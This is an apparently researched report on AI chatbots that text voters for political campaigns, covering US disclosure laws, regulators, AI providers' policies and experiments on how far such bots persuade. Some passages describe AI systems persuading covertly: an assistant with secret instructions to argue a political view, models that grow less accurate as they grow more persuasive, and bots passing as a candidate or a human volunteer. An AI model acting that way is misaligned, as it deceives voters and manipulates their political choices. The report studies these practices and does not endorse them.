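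The legislature narrowed the bill so that it no longer covered the bots, probably without having them in mind. The North Dakota House Government and Veterans Affairs Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) include the testimony from both chambers. In January 2025 Sandy McMerty, the deputy secretary of state, described a bill that required a label on any political communication that used AI to generate images, video, audio or text. That version would have covered every bot that texted a North Dakotan. Tech ND, an industry group, testified against it. A week later the sponsor, Representative Jonathan Warrey, proposed an amendment containing the wording on impersonation and the exemption for text.

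By March, Erika White, the state election director, was telling senators that her office had worked with Warrey and Tech ND to ensure "a narrow application". She gave grammar and spelling tools as examples of what they wanted to leave out. Exempting those tools would keep a spell-checked press release from needing a warning label, but an exemption for "text generation" covers much more than grammar and spelling.

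White's testimony and some press coverage still described the bill in its original, broad terms. When the governor signed it in April, North Dakota Monitor's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* reported that it would require a disclaimer on any political communication created wholly or partly by AI tools. Javaid's account of North Dakota may well be based on a summary like this one.

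North Dakota's HB 1167 took effect on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Mandating disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence in political communications*. The law sets no penalty of its own, but Hayden Goldberg, a researcher who submitted testimony, pointed out that breaking any rule in its chapter of the state code is a class A misdemeanor unless another penalty applies. That carries up to 360 days in jail and a fine of up to $3,000. The legislature didn't adopt Goldberg's proposal to let candidates and prosecutors ask a court to stop an unlabelled message. Goldberg argued that punishing the sender later doesn't help the people who are still receiving it.

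Two older rules in the same chapter may matter more to a texting campaign. Goldberg's testimony quotes one that requires every political advertisement to name whoever paid for it, and cites another that prohibits advertisements the publisher knows are false or publishes with reckless disregard for the truth. Neither rule depends on whether a person or a bot wrote the text. A bot's reply to a single voter may not count as an "advertisement", but the starter text sent to everyone probably does.

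### New Jersey's pending bill

Javaid's claim about New Jersey was better supported. She wrote that campaigns there "may soon" have to disclose the use of generative AI when they give voters election information. The bill, A4729, fits campaign texting bots far better than either of the laws already in force. The law firm O'Toole Scrivo describes its terms in *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026).

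A4729 would cover any chatbot that uses generative AI to give voters election-related information, such as polling places, registration rules and mail-in ballots. It would also cover a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions and qualifications, which are most of what a campaign's bot talks about. The bill explicitly includes text, and its disclosure duty would apply all year, regardless of intent. The notice would have to identify the content as coming from a generative AI system, so "I'm a virtual assistant", the wording Defend Our Courts used in Wisconsin, would probably not be enough.

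Voters would have to get the notice before the content, but not necessarily in the first message. If a member of Ruiz's staff wrote the starter text, the campaign could arguably put the label at the top of the bot's first reply. The notice must also be hard for later users to remove, where technically feasible. That requirement makes sense for a video that people repost, but it is difficult to see what it would mean for a text.

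The bill may not fully cover federal races. O'Toole Scrivo says its definition of "candidate" includes people running for state, county, municipal and school-district offices. If it covers no others, a bot could discuss a US House candidate's record without a label, but would need one if it told the voter where to vote.

The penalty would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. If every unlabelled conversation counted as an offence, a programme with 10,000 conversations, like the Wisconsin one, would owe about $120 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but even a few offences would cost more than labelling the messages.

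The bill's requirements did not apply to the midterms. Assembly member Alexander Schnall sponsored the bill and introduced it with colleagues on 10 March 2026. The latest action listed in Legilist's *A 4729* (2026) is the bill's referral to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 11 May, and O'Toole Scrivo still described it as pending on 22 June. It would take effect 30 days after enactment.

| | California SB 1001 | North Dakota HB 1167 | New Jersey A4729 |
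|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 2019 | In force since August 2025 | In committee at last record |
| Who must comply | Anyone using a bot online to influence a vote or a sale | Anyone acting for a political purpose | Chatbots giving voters election or candidate information |
| Ordinary text messages | Doubtful | Exempt if AI only writes the text | Covered |
| Intent to mislead | Required | Not required | Not required |
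| When notice is due | No set time | On the content itself | Before the content |
| Penalty | None in the section | Class A misdemeanor by default | $6,000, then $12,000 |

Another New Jersey bill, S3702, goes much further. According to LegiPlex, it would prohibit publishing AI-generated communications meant to influence an election during the 90 days before the vote. If a text to one voter counts as publishing, the bill would have banned all candid
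texting bots in the state from early August, even if their messages were labelled as AI. Such a broad ban would be far harder to defend in court than a labelling requirement.

### Other chatbot laws

Several states have newer laws on chatbots that fail to disclose what they are, but legislators wrote them for other products. Utah's and Maine's laws deal with commerce. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion" chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* discusses it alongside an earlier New York law that also covers them. The law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that a system meets California's definition only if it can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions and address a user's social or emotional needs.

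Most people would not call answering questions about property tax companionship, and a campaign could easily argue that. A lonely voter might still get some comfort from Vector Political's agent, since Marty Santalucia told Javaid that some people talk to it for hours.

New Jersey's A4732, one of A4729's sister bills, would require AI companions to give a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. This rule would suit texting bots, since a voter who spent an evening texting with Ruiz's persona would be reminded that they weren't talking to Ruiz. As drafted, though, the bill covers only systems that simulate a sustained relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It probably wouldn't cover a bot that only asks questions like "Which issue matters most to you this year?"

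### Why deepfake laws miss these bots

More than two dozen states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Almost all of them cover images, audio and video but not written messages. Goldberg, who had studied ten of the labelling laws for a master's thesis at Oxford, told the North Dakota committee that the reasoning behind them was that people treat a video as proof that something happened, and a deepfake exploits that. He quoted an Idaho legislator who wanted voters to know that when they see a candidate's face and hear her voice, she really said those words.

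Legislators had a sensible reason to start with video, since people don't generally treat a text message as proof the way they treat a video. Many of them also voted before the texting bots of 2026 were on the market. But deepfake laws were not meant to address voters' confusion about who is reading their replies, which the bots can cause even if everything they send is true.

Since 2024, Wisconsin has required a label on political audio and video made with generative AI. Defend Our Courts could use a bot to text more than a million people there in 2026 without falling under that law, because the bot sent only written messages.

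Some deepfake bills would also apply only near an election. New Jersey's S2129, a fairly typical one, would cover deceptive audio or visual media distributed within 90 days of an election, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S2129* (2026). Goldberg urged North Dakota to choose an even shorter period of 30 to 45 days, arguing that courts are more likely to accept a narrow restriction on political speech. Television ads have most of their effect in those last weeks, but a texting bot may start months earlier, as Vector Political's did.

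Even a deepfake law that included text and applied all year might not cover a bot that texts as a candidate with the candidate's permission. S2129 would require intent to deceive a voter with false information about a candidate, a ballot question or the election. Ruiz approved her bot, and if it describes her positions correctly, the only false information it gives voters is that she is writing the messages herself.

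In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two 2024 California laws on deceptive election content, one of them on First Amendment grounds. Legislators who want to add text messages to a deepfake law would have to consider the risk that a court would strike down the whole law.

### The FCC and the New Hampshire robocall

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls and broadcasting, acted on AI in campaigns before any other federal agency. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call while working for Dean Phillips, the Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A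 New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent before using one in a robocall, even if they mean no harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the ruling helps state attorneys general pursue offenders but doesn't by itself protect or educate the people called.

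The ruling matters a good deal for AI phone callers like Ashley, which Shamaine Daniels used in Pennsylvania. It doesn't cover texting bots, because a text has no voice. In 2023, a federal appeals court had already ruled that an ordinary text message is not a "prerecorded voice."

The 1991 law also restricts automatic dialling, and this restriction does cover texts. Campaigns once had to recruit volunteers to press "send" because of it. The Supreme Court made the rule much weaker in 2021 by deciding that an automatic dialler must use a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts people from the voter file usually doesn't use one. Although the decision wasn't about AI, it probably did more than any AI policy to make it practical for software to start these conversations as well as continue them.

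In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules on AI-generated calls and texts. Its definition of an AI-generated call included text written by a large language model, which fit these bots fairly well. When asking for people's consent, callers would have had to tell them that they might get AI-generated calls or texts. Callers using AI voices would also have had to say so at the start of each call. But the part about texts applied to messages from automatic diallers, and most campaign texting after 2021 fell outside that category, so the proposal might have changed less than its definition suggested.

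It was still only a proposal when Brendan Carr became the commission's chairman in January 2025. A separate July 2024 plan to require labels on AI-generated content in radio and television political ads was also still a proposal, and Carr had opposed it. Javaid's July 2026 summary of the rules mentioned only states.

### The FEC and the authorised bot

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in federal races. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign ads. In September 2024 the commission declined and instead issued an interpretation of the existing law on "fraudulent misrepresentation". It said the law applies to deception by any technology, including AI, so no special rule was necessary.

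The law bars federal candidates, and their employees or agents, from fraudulently claiming to speak or write for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from fraudulently claiming to speak or write for a candidate or party to raise money.

It is hard to see how either part could apply to a bot that the candidate has authorised. The law covers false claims of authority, but Ruiz's bot does write on her behalf, and the company running it is her agent. A voter may wrongly believe that Ruiz is writing the texts herself, but the same is true of a letter that a staffer drafts for her signature. By the FEC's own reasoning, the law applies in the same way whether a staffer or a language model does the writing.

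The law does protect Ruiz from other people's bots. The first part would apply if her opponent's campaign set up a fake Ruiz that insulted veterans, and the second would apply if a stranger's fake Ruiz asked for donations. But an independent group that admires Ruiz could launch an unauthorised persona that writes "I'm Ellen Ruiz" and asks only for votes. Neither part seems to cover this, because the group is not a candidate or a candidate's agent and isn't raising money.

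The FEC has no authority over state races such as Wisconsin's. For much of 2025 it also lacked the four members it needs to take enforcement action, so it might have taken a long time to act on even a clear violation.

### Federal moves against state AI laws

The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

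An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's and North Dakota's laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. That matters little for texting bots, because neither law does much about them. The order is more likely to matter in states like New Jersey, where legislators have to decide whether passing a bill is worth risking a lawsuit. The task force seems unlikely to target a labeling requirement for election information first, but a cautious committee chair might still prefer to wait to act.

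### Dean.Bot and OpenAI's rules

In January 2024, OpenAI shut down Dean.Bot, a website chatbot that imitated the candidate Dean Phillips. No regulator had shut down a candidate's chatbot. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Phillips, had paid an AI company called Delphi to build the bot using OpenAI's technology. The site told visitors that they were talking to an AI. (Dean.Bot has no connection with the Dean Machine, Clark Dean's chatbot in Georgia.)

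Earlier that month, OpenAI had published its policy for that year's elections, which prohibited chatbots that "pretend to be real people" and gave candidates as an example. The policy also prohibited using OpenAI's tools to build applications for political campaigning. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and the bot went offline within days of its launch.

Dean.Bot was shut down despite its label. OpenAI cited its bans on campaigning and on impersonating someone without consent. Consent from Phillips would have resolved only the second problem. Under the rules of early 2024, a product like IONCandidate or a virtual assistant like Convos's could not have run on OpenAI's models, even with the candidate's approval.

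OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning when it rewrote its usage policies in October 2025. Taken literally, the ban would cover much of what political consultants do with ChatGPT every day, and OpenAI evidently doesn't enforce it that way. A bot that texts 100,000 voters is much closer to what the ban is meant to prevent. It is harder to predict whether OpenAI would act against one now, because texting bots, unlike Dean.Bot, have no public website.

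### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to prohibit campaigning and lobbying in general. It relaxed this rule in September 2025 and now focuses on prohibiting uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve voter and campaign targeting. A bot that only answers questions on a candidate's website could probably comply. One that texts people from a list of undecided voters, as in Wisconsin, looks a lot like voter targeting.

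Anthropic's policy also requires businesses that offer a chatbot to the public to tell users at the start of each session that they are talking to an AI. Javaid attributed nearly the same rule to California and North Dakota, but Anthropic's policy applies only to companies that use Claude.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has no general ban on campaigning, but it prohibits impersonating someone without explicit disclosure in order to deceive, and passing off AI output as solely human work for the same purpose. The policy would allow a labelled persona, but an unlabelled one would likely violate it even if the candidate had approved it, because the rules depend on whether people are deceived.

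By contrast, Meta's rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibit impersonating a person only when it is done without consent or authorisation, and Ruiz has given hers. They also prohibit presenting the model's output as human-generated. A persona that writes "I'm typing this from the campaign bus" would break that rule, but one that never mentions AI might not.

The companies also differ in how they can enforce their rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can usually cut off a customer, since the customer's software has to contact their servers for every reply. A vendor that has downloaded Llama can run it on its own computers, so Meta can't cut it off in the same way. Meta could sue for breach of the licence, but only if it discovered the breach.

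### Phone carriers

The phone carriers have more practical power over campaign texting than any of these companies, because they can stop the messages. Since 2023 they have blocked software from sending texts to Americans through ordinary ten-digit numbers unless the sender has registered. To register, a campaign submits its details, a description of its programme and some sample messages to The Campaign Registry, a company that keeps the records for the carriers. Campaign Verify, a nonprofit, also checks that political committees are who they claim to be.

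Stefanie Party, the Cleveland voter, complained to Javaid that she didn't know who was texting her, and this system partly addresses that. Carriers collect information about who is sending the texts, but they do so to control spam, and it doesn't appear on the recipient's phone.

Registration also covers the sender and the type of message, so carriers learn little from it about who or what writes the replies. The sample messages would normally be opening texts, which look the same whether a volunteer or a language model handles the rest of the conversation. The carriers' trade association has a stricter principle, that organisations should get people's consent before texting them, but the number of political texts some people receive suggests that campaigns don't follow it strictly.

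### Which model the vendors use

Which AI company's rules apply to a bot depends on the model it uses. The vendors Convos, aKillion and Vector Political did not name a model in the interviews and launch material that introduced their bots.

Javaid described aKillion as a platform that lets people run their own language models. This could mean that aKillion runs a downloaded model on its own servers, in which case no AI company could switch off a candidate persona as OpenAI switched off Dean.Bot. It could also loosely describe a customised version of another company's model, and that company might already prohibit candidate personas.

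Vendors may have ordinary commercial reasons for not naming the company behind their AI model. Many software companies don't name their suppliers, and vendors may switch models every few months as prices fall. But a vendor whose supplier prohibits political campaigning has a particular reason to hide the connection. A campaign should ask which supplier the vendor uses before signing a contract, if only because a supplier that discovers the bot in late October could end the programme a week before the election.

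## Whether the conversations change votes, and whether disclosure matters

In several large experiments from 2025 and 2026, chatbots changed people's political opinions, even when people knew they were talking to an AI. But most of these experiments used paid volunteers, whereas a campaign texting bot first has to get a reply from someone who never asked to hear from it. Its effect on an election is therefore likely to be much smaller than the headline results suggest.

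### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran the experiments closest to campaign work, testing chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, December 2025). More than 2,000 Americans picked the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a president and explained why. A chatbot prompted with their answers then argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes.

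According to AEI, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The effect on stated votes was smaller. Among everyone who talked to the pro-Harris bot, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 points, while the pro-Trump bot raised his share by 1.4 points.

The bots also made supporters more inclined to vote. On a 100-point scale, Harris supporters rated their chance of voting 2.4 points higher after talking to her bot, and Trump supporters 2.6 points higher after talking to his. At least half had already rated their chance at 100, so the gains came mostly from people who were less sure. A campaign might find this more useful than persuasion, since supporters are probably more willing than opponents to answer its texts. In Canada, however, the bots did not reliably make supporters more likely to vote.

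The effects on vote choice were larger in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people completed the experiments. Canadians who had talked to a bot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for his party than those who had talked to a bot supporting Pierre Poilievre. That gap overstates what one campaign could achieve, because it combines the effects of two bots arguing for opposite sides. The Carney bot gained 5.0 points for its side from before the chat to after it.

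One plausible reason for the smaller American effects is that few voters still had an open mind about Trump. If so, a bot can help an obscure candidate, like the invented Ellen Ruiz, more than it can help a presidential nominee.

Accounts differ on what participants expected. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the researchers told all participants they were talking to an AI. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew it would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". The supplement is the better evidence because it sets out the procedure in detail. A voter who gets a text from Ruiz for Congress has more reason to be on guard, so a campaign's bot may persuade less than the study's chatbots did.

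### Persuasive models and accurate ones

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study published in Science in 2025, examined why some chatbots persuade better than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. In a follow-up with one of the models, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

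Supplying facts worked best. Models told to use information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective than facts. Similarly, in the Canadian experiment, the Poilievre bot gained 7.2 points for its side with its usual instructions, but only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

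Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Personal data may therefore be more useful to a campaign for choosing whom to text than for deciding what the bot should write.

The study also found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professionals, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate.

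The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. More likely, the falsehoods appeared because a model instructed to produce a lot of facts runs out of accurate ones.

A bot that keeps to its campaign's approved material, as Convos promises, has fewer facts to use, so it would probably be less persuasive than the models in these experiments.

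### Conversations, messages and advertisements

If facts account for most of the persuasion, a campaign could put them in an ordinary message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this by having some people read a 200-word AI-written argument with no chance to reply. Arguments written by two different models moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models moved it 2.9 and 3.6 points further, so about two thirds of the total effect required no conversation.

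Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found even less benefit from conversation. Their AI messages changed attitudes and increased support for candidates who shared the messages' views, but the researchers found no evidence that interaction persuaded people much more than a single generic message. The *Science* experiments measured this difference directly and were far larger than most in the field, so conversation probably adds some persuasive effect, at least for people who are paying attention.

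As models have improved, bots have gone from matching campaign advertisements to beating them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, described an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. A chat with a bot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost exactly the same effect as a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they beat standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

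Even so, a video can work on someone who never replies to it.

### Bots against debaters and canvassers

Texting bots mostly compete with volunteers, so the most relevant comparison is with people who persuade by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people in Britain with either an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation, without telling them which. The human persuaders included members of the public, world champion debaters and professional canvassers.

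AI models moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They reached 9.7 points after further coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, but were still about four points behind the AI.

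The AI lost this advantage when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Without limits, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With limits based on the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

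A texting bot is more like the limited version, because a 294-word reply would fill about a dozen text segments and few voters would read it on a phone. So the AI's full advantage over people probably doesn't carry over to campaign texting. But most volunteers aren't champion debaters, and the limited AI still had about twice the effect of ordinary members of the public. A volunteer who believes in the candidate might do better than a stranger doing a paid task.

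The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If a bot starts conversations in spring, as Vector Political's may have done, little of their effect would remain by November unless voters kept talking to it.

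The AI also raised more money. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm increased it by 7 pence. Campaign bots often ask for donations, so their vendors may like this result best. But giving away part of a bonus within a survey is much easier than entering card details to donate to a politician, and the researchers could detect neither effect when they offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

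### People who did not ask for a text

In the debater experiment, participants earned about £12 an hour and had to stay for at least two rounds of messages. Those who discussed politics typically talked for 14 minutes. A person who gets a campaign text has not agreed to a conversation and can stop at any time, and in Wisconsin about 99 per cent never replied. According to AIhub, David Rand, who worked on both the Nature and Science studies, said that bots can persuade only people who engage with them.

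The conversations in the experiments ran to about ten texts, but according to Javaid's figures, most people who reply to the bots stop sooner. Someone who only asks where to vote has a different experience from the participants in those experiments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited participants for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* through state voter files, as a campaign would. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, signed up for a study that paid them. The people who made it into the experiment were more Democratic than voters in general and more likely to have voted in 2024.

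For eight weeks, some of them used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It never came up for 40 per cent of them, even though the researchers tried to create openings. Support moved by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a paid survey, and their support moved by 21 points.

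A campaign texting bot falls somewhere between the open conversation and the covert assistant. Ruiz's bot is open about whose side it is on, so a voter who argues with it at length about hospital funding is having something like the open conversation. But the covert assistant typically wrote only about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A voter who asks one question and gets one short answer reads an amount closer to the covert assistant's.

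The covert effect was small even among people who encountered the argument, so the argument's rarity alone does not explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. They cite Kalla and David Broockman's earlier review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

A paid survey participant, however, talks about whatever the researchers choose, while the nurse who texts Ruiz's bot about hospital funding wants an answer. The Wisconsin voters were also choosing between judges most of them knew little about. Each conversation with a campaign's bot might therefore have more effect than one in a survey, but there would be far fewer conversations for every person the campaign contacted.

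### From points to votes

The experiments report their results in points, but the points measure different things:

| Experiment | Participants | Did they know it was an AI? | What was measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | Over 2,000 | Yes | Likely Trump voters' preference, 0–100 | 3.9 points |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | Yes | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 9.4 points on average |
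| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 6,923, including the donation experiment | Not told | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | About 13 points |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | 632 in this group | Yes | Share supporting a $1,500 monthly payment | 21 percentage points |
| Velez and colleagues, covert assistant | 1,422 in this group | Yes, but not its purpose | Share supporting a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point, not distinguishable from zero |

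A shift on a preference scale may not change any votes. On a scale where 100 means full support for Trump, a group of his supporters could all move from 90 to 86, lowering their average by 4 points without losing him a vote. If they all started at 52, the same shift could lose him every vote in the group.

On basic income, the open conversation moved people by only about half a step on a five-step scale. That shift became 21 percentage points when the researchers counted supporters as voting yes and everyone else, including neutral people, as voting no, so many participants must have been close to the line between neutral and support.

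Suppose a campaign's bot holds 21,316 conversations, near the low end of the total that Vector Political reported by July. If each one shifted support by 3 points, and that shift carried over fully into votes, the candidate would gain about 640 votes. If all of those votes came from her opponent, her lead would grow by twice that number, because he would lose each vote she gained.

That figure would shrink to between 230 and 270 votes if the conversations took place a month before the election and their effect faded as it did in the Science study. Few campaigns could hold that many conversations anyway. A US House district has about 760,000 residents. Even if Ruiz could text all of them, children included, she would have about 6,800 conversations at the Wisconsin response rate, which would produce about 205 votes before any fading.

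A gain of that size could decide a very close race, but it would have made no difference to Ace Parsi, who trailed by about 39,000 votes with most of the count complete. Winning those votes wouldn't be especially cheap either. At the Wisconsin response rate, 21,316 conversations would take about 2.4 million texts. Sending that many short texts at Scale to Win's advertised rate would cost about $35,500, or $55 for each of the 640 votes, before any vendor charge for the AI.

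The figures vendors have published cannot test this arithmetic because they cover replies, conversations and donations, not votes. A proper trial would assign similar voters to groups at random, but sending everyone the same starter text and putting a bot behind only half of them would need too many people. With a response rate of 0.9 per cent, a 3-point effect on the people who replied would be a difference of 0.027 points across the whole list. Detecting that reliably would take about 54 million people in each half.

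It would be much easier to wait until people replied and then randomly give half the bot and the other half a link to the candidate's website. With 10,000 replies, roughly what Convos got in Wisconsin, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a turnout difference of about 3 percentage points. They could find out who voted from public records. Vote choice is harder to measure because ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to survey people afterwards and hope enough answered.

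### What an AI label does

The Nature and Science results suggest that disclosure does not stop persuasion, since participants knew they were talking to an AI. Researchers have to give different people the same words with different labels to find out whether a label weakens persuasion.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference.

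The study was large enough to put useful limits on the AI label's effect. Compared with no label, it could have reduced persuasion by at most 1.7 points, about a fifth of the total, or increased it by at most 2.0. Most people who saw a label believed it, so the result isn't due to their ignoring it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

This result may not apply directly to campaign texts. The experiment reflects attitudes to AI in 2024 and used single messages on issues that few people feel strongly about. "Expert AI model" is also a more flattering label than "automated campaign assistant". Still, Gallegos and colleagues cite research on conversations that also found no significant difference between labels.

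People can also recognise persuasion and be persuaded anyway. In the basic income experiment, participants rated the open conversation as far more biased, and far more obviously meant to persuade them, than a chat about autumn. It still changed their views much more than the covert assistant did.

AI labels seem to reduce belief more for pictures than for written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which people who saw a label on an AI-made image were less likely to believe what the image implied. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if the event in it happened, while an argument for paying college athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Labels on campaign texts are therefore unlikely to protect voters from a one-sided argument or a false statistic, though voters would still learn that they are texting with a bot.

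### Longer conversations and lower trust

Even if labels reduce persuasion very little, they could discourage people from replying. Andrew Missey's anecdotal evidence from Convos suggests that some people talk for longer when they know they are talking to an AI, and some research supports his view. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI, and more willing to look for further information about it.

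But a longer average conversation does not prove that disclosure makes anyone talk more. Suppose 100 people reply to an unlabelled text, of whom 60 send two messages each and 40 send ten. The average is 5.2 messages. If a label deters 40 of the people who would have sent two, the average rises to 7.3, even though nobody has sent more messages and the campaign has lost 40 conversations.

Convos could answer the question by adding "I'm an AI" to a random half of its starter texts and comparing the reply rates. A list the size of the Wisconsin one would be large enough.

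*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides better evidence than Missey's anecdote, though it concerns imagined conversations. In the study, 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaign's stated aim was either to share information or to change the person's mind.

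People were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. In Britain, those who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. This fits Missey's account that some people prefer to know they are texting an AI.

However, they thought less of the campaign. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the AI outreach 0.58 points less acceptable than the human version and judged the organisation behind it 0.55 points more harshly. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. The British results were similar. In both countries, describing the aim as persuasion had a separate negative effect and made people feel a greater threat to their freedom to decide.

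This gives campaigns a reason to hide the AI even if disclosure doesn't reduce replies or persuasion. An unlabelled bot can pass for a volunteer and avoid the penalty until somebody finds out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure people's reaction to finding out, which could well be worse than their reaction to a label.

### When the bot writes as the candidate

Many people cannot tell whether an unlabelled message was written by a human or an AI. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 per cent of participants who saw the AI's message without a label thought a human had written it, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Short replies may make it harder to tell. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited their AI to human length and speed, participants rated it 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale of how human it seemed.

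Telling a person from an AI is a different task from telling Ruiz from an imitation of her. A voter who has never exchanged texts with Ruiz has little to compare the bot's texts with. Knowing her speeches might not help much, since her staff can give them to the model.

These labelling results apply reasonably well to virtual assistants but less well to candidate personas. The human alternative in the study by Gallegos and colleagues was an unnamed policy expert, whose attention meant nothing special to the reader. A voter who believes that Ruiz has taken ten minutes to text her personally may feel flattered, or feel that she owes Ruiz something. An AI label would remove that feeling without changing the facts about the hospital bill.

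An experiment could separate the two effects by giving voters the same answers from an unlabelled persona, a labelled persona and a labelled assistant. If the unlabelled persona won more support than the other two, the extra support would have come from voters believing they were talking to the candidate.

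## When the bot gets it wrong

Campaign texting bots can give voters false answers even when staff have approved every document the software uses, because staff don't approve the replies themselves. Some mistakes mainly embarrass the candidate, but others could keep a voter from casting a valid ballot, and those are probably harder to notice.

### How answers go wrong

An LLM can invent a fact that sounds right. Matt Lusty, a founding partner of the firm Election Hive, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom to vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate, citing a Donald Trump endorsement that the candidate did not have. Lusty was not using a campaign's bot, but one could make the same mistake or invent a policy position. If the bot for Ellen Ruiz, the fictional state senator, told a voter that the nurses' union had endorsed her, the voter would have little reason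 to doubt it.

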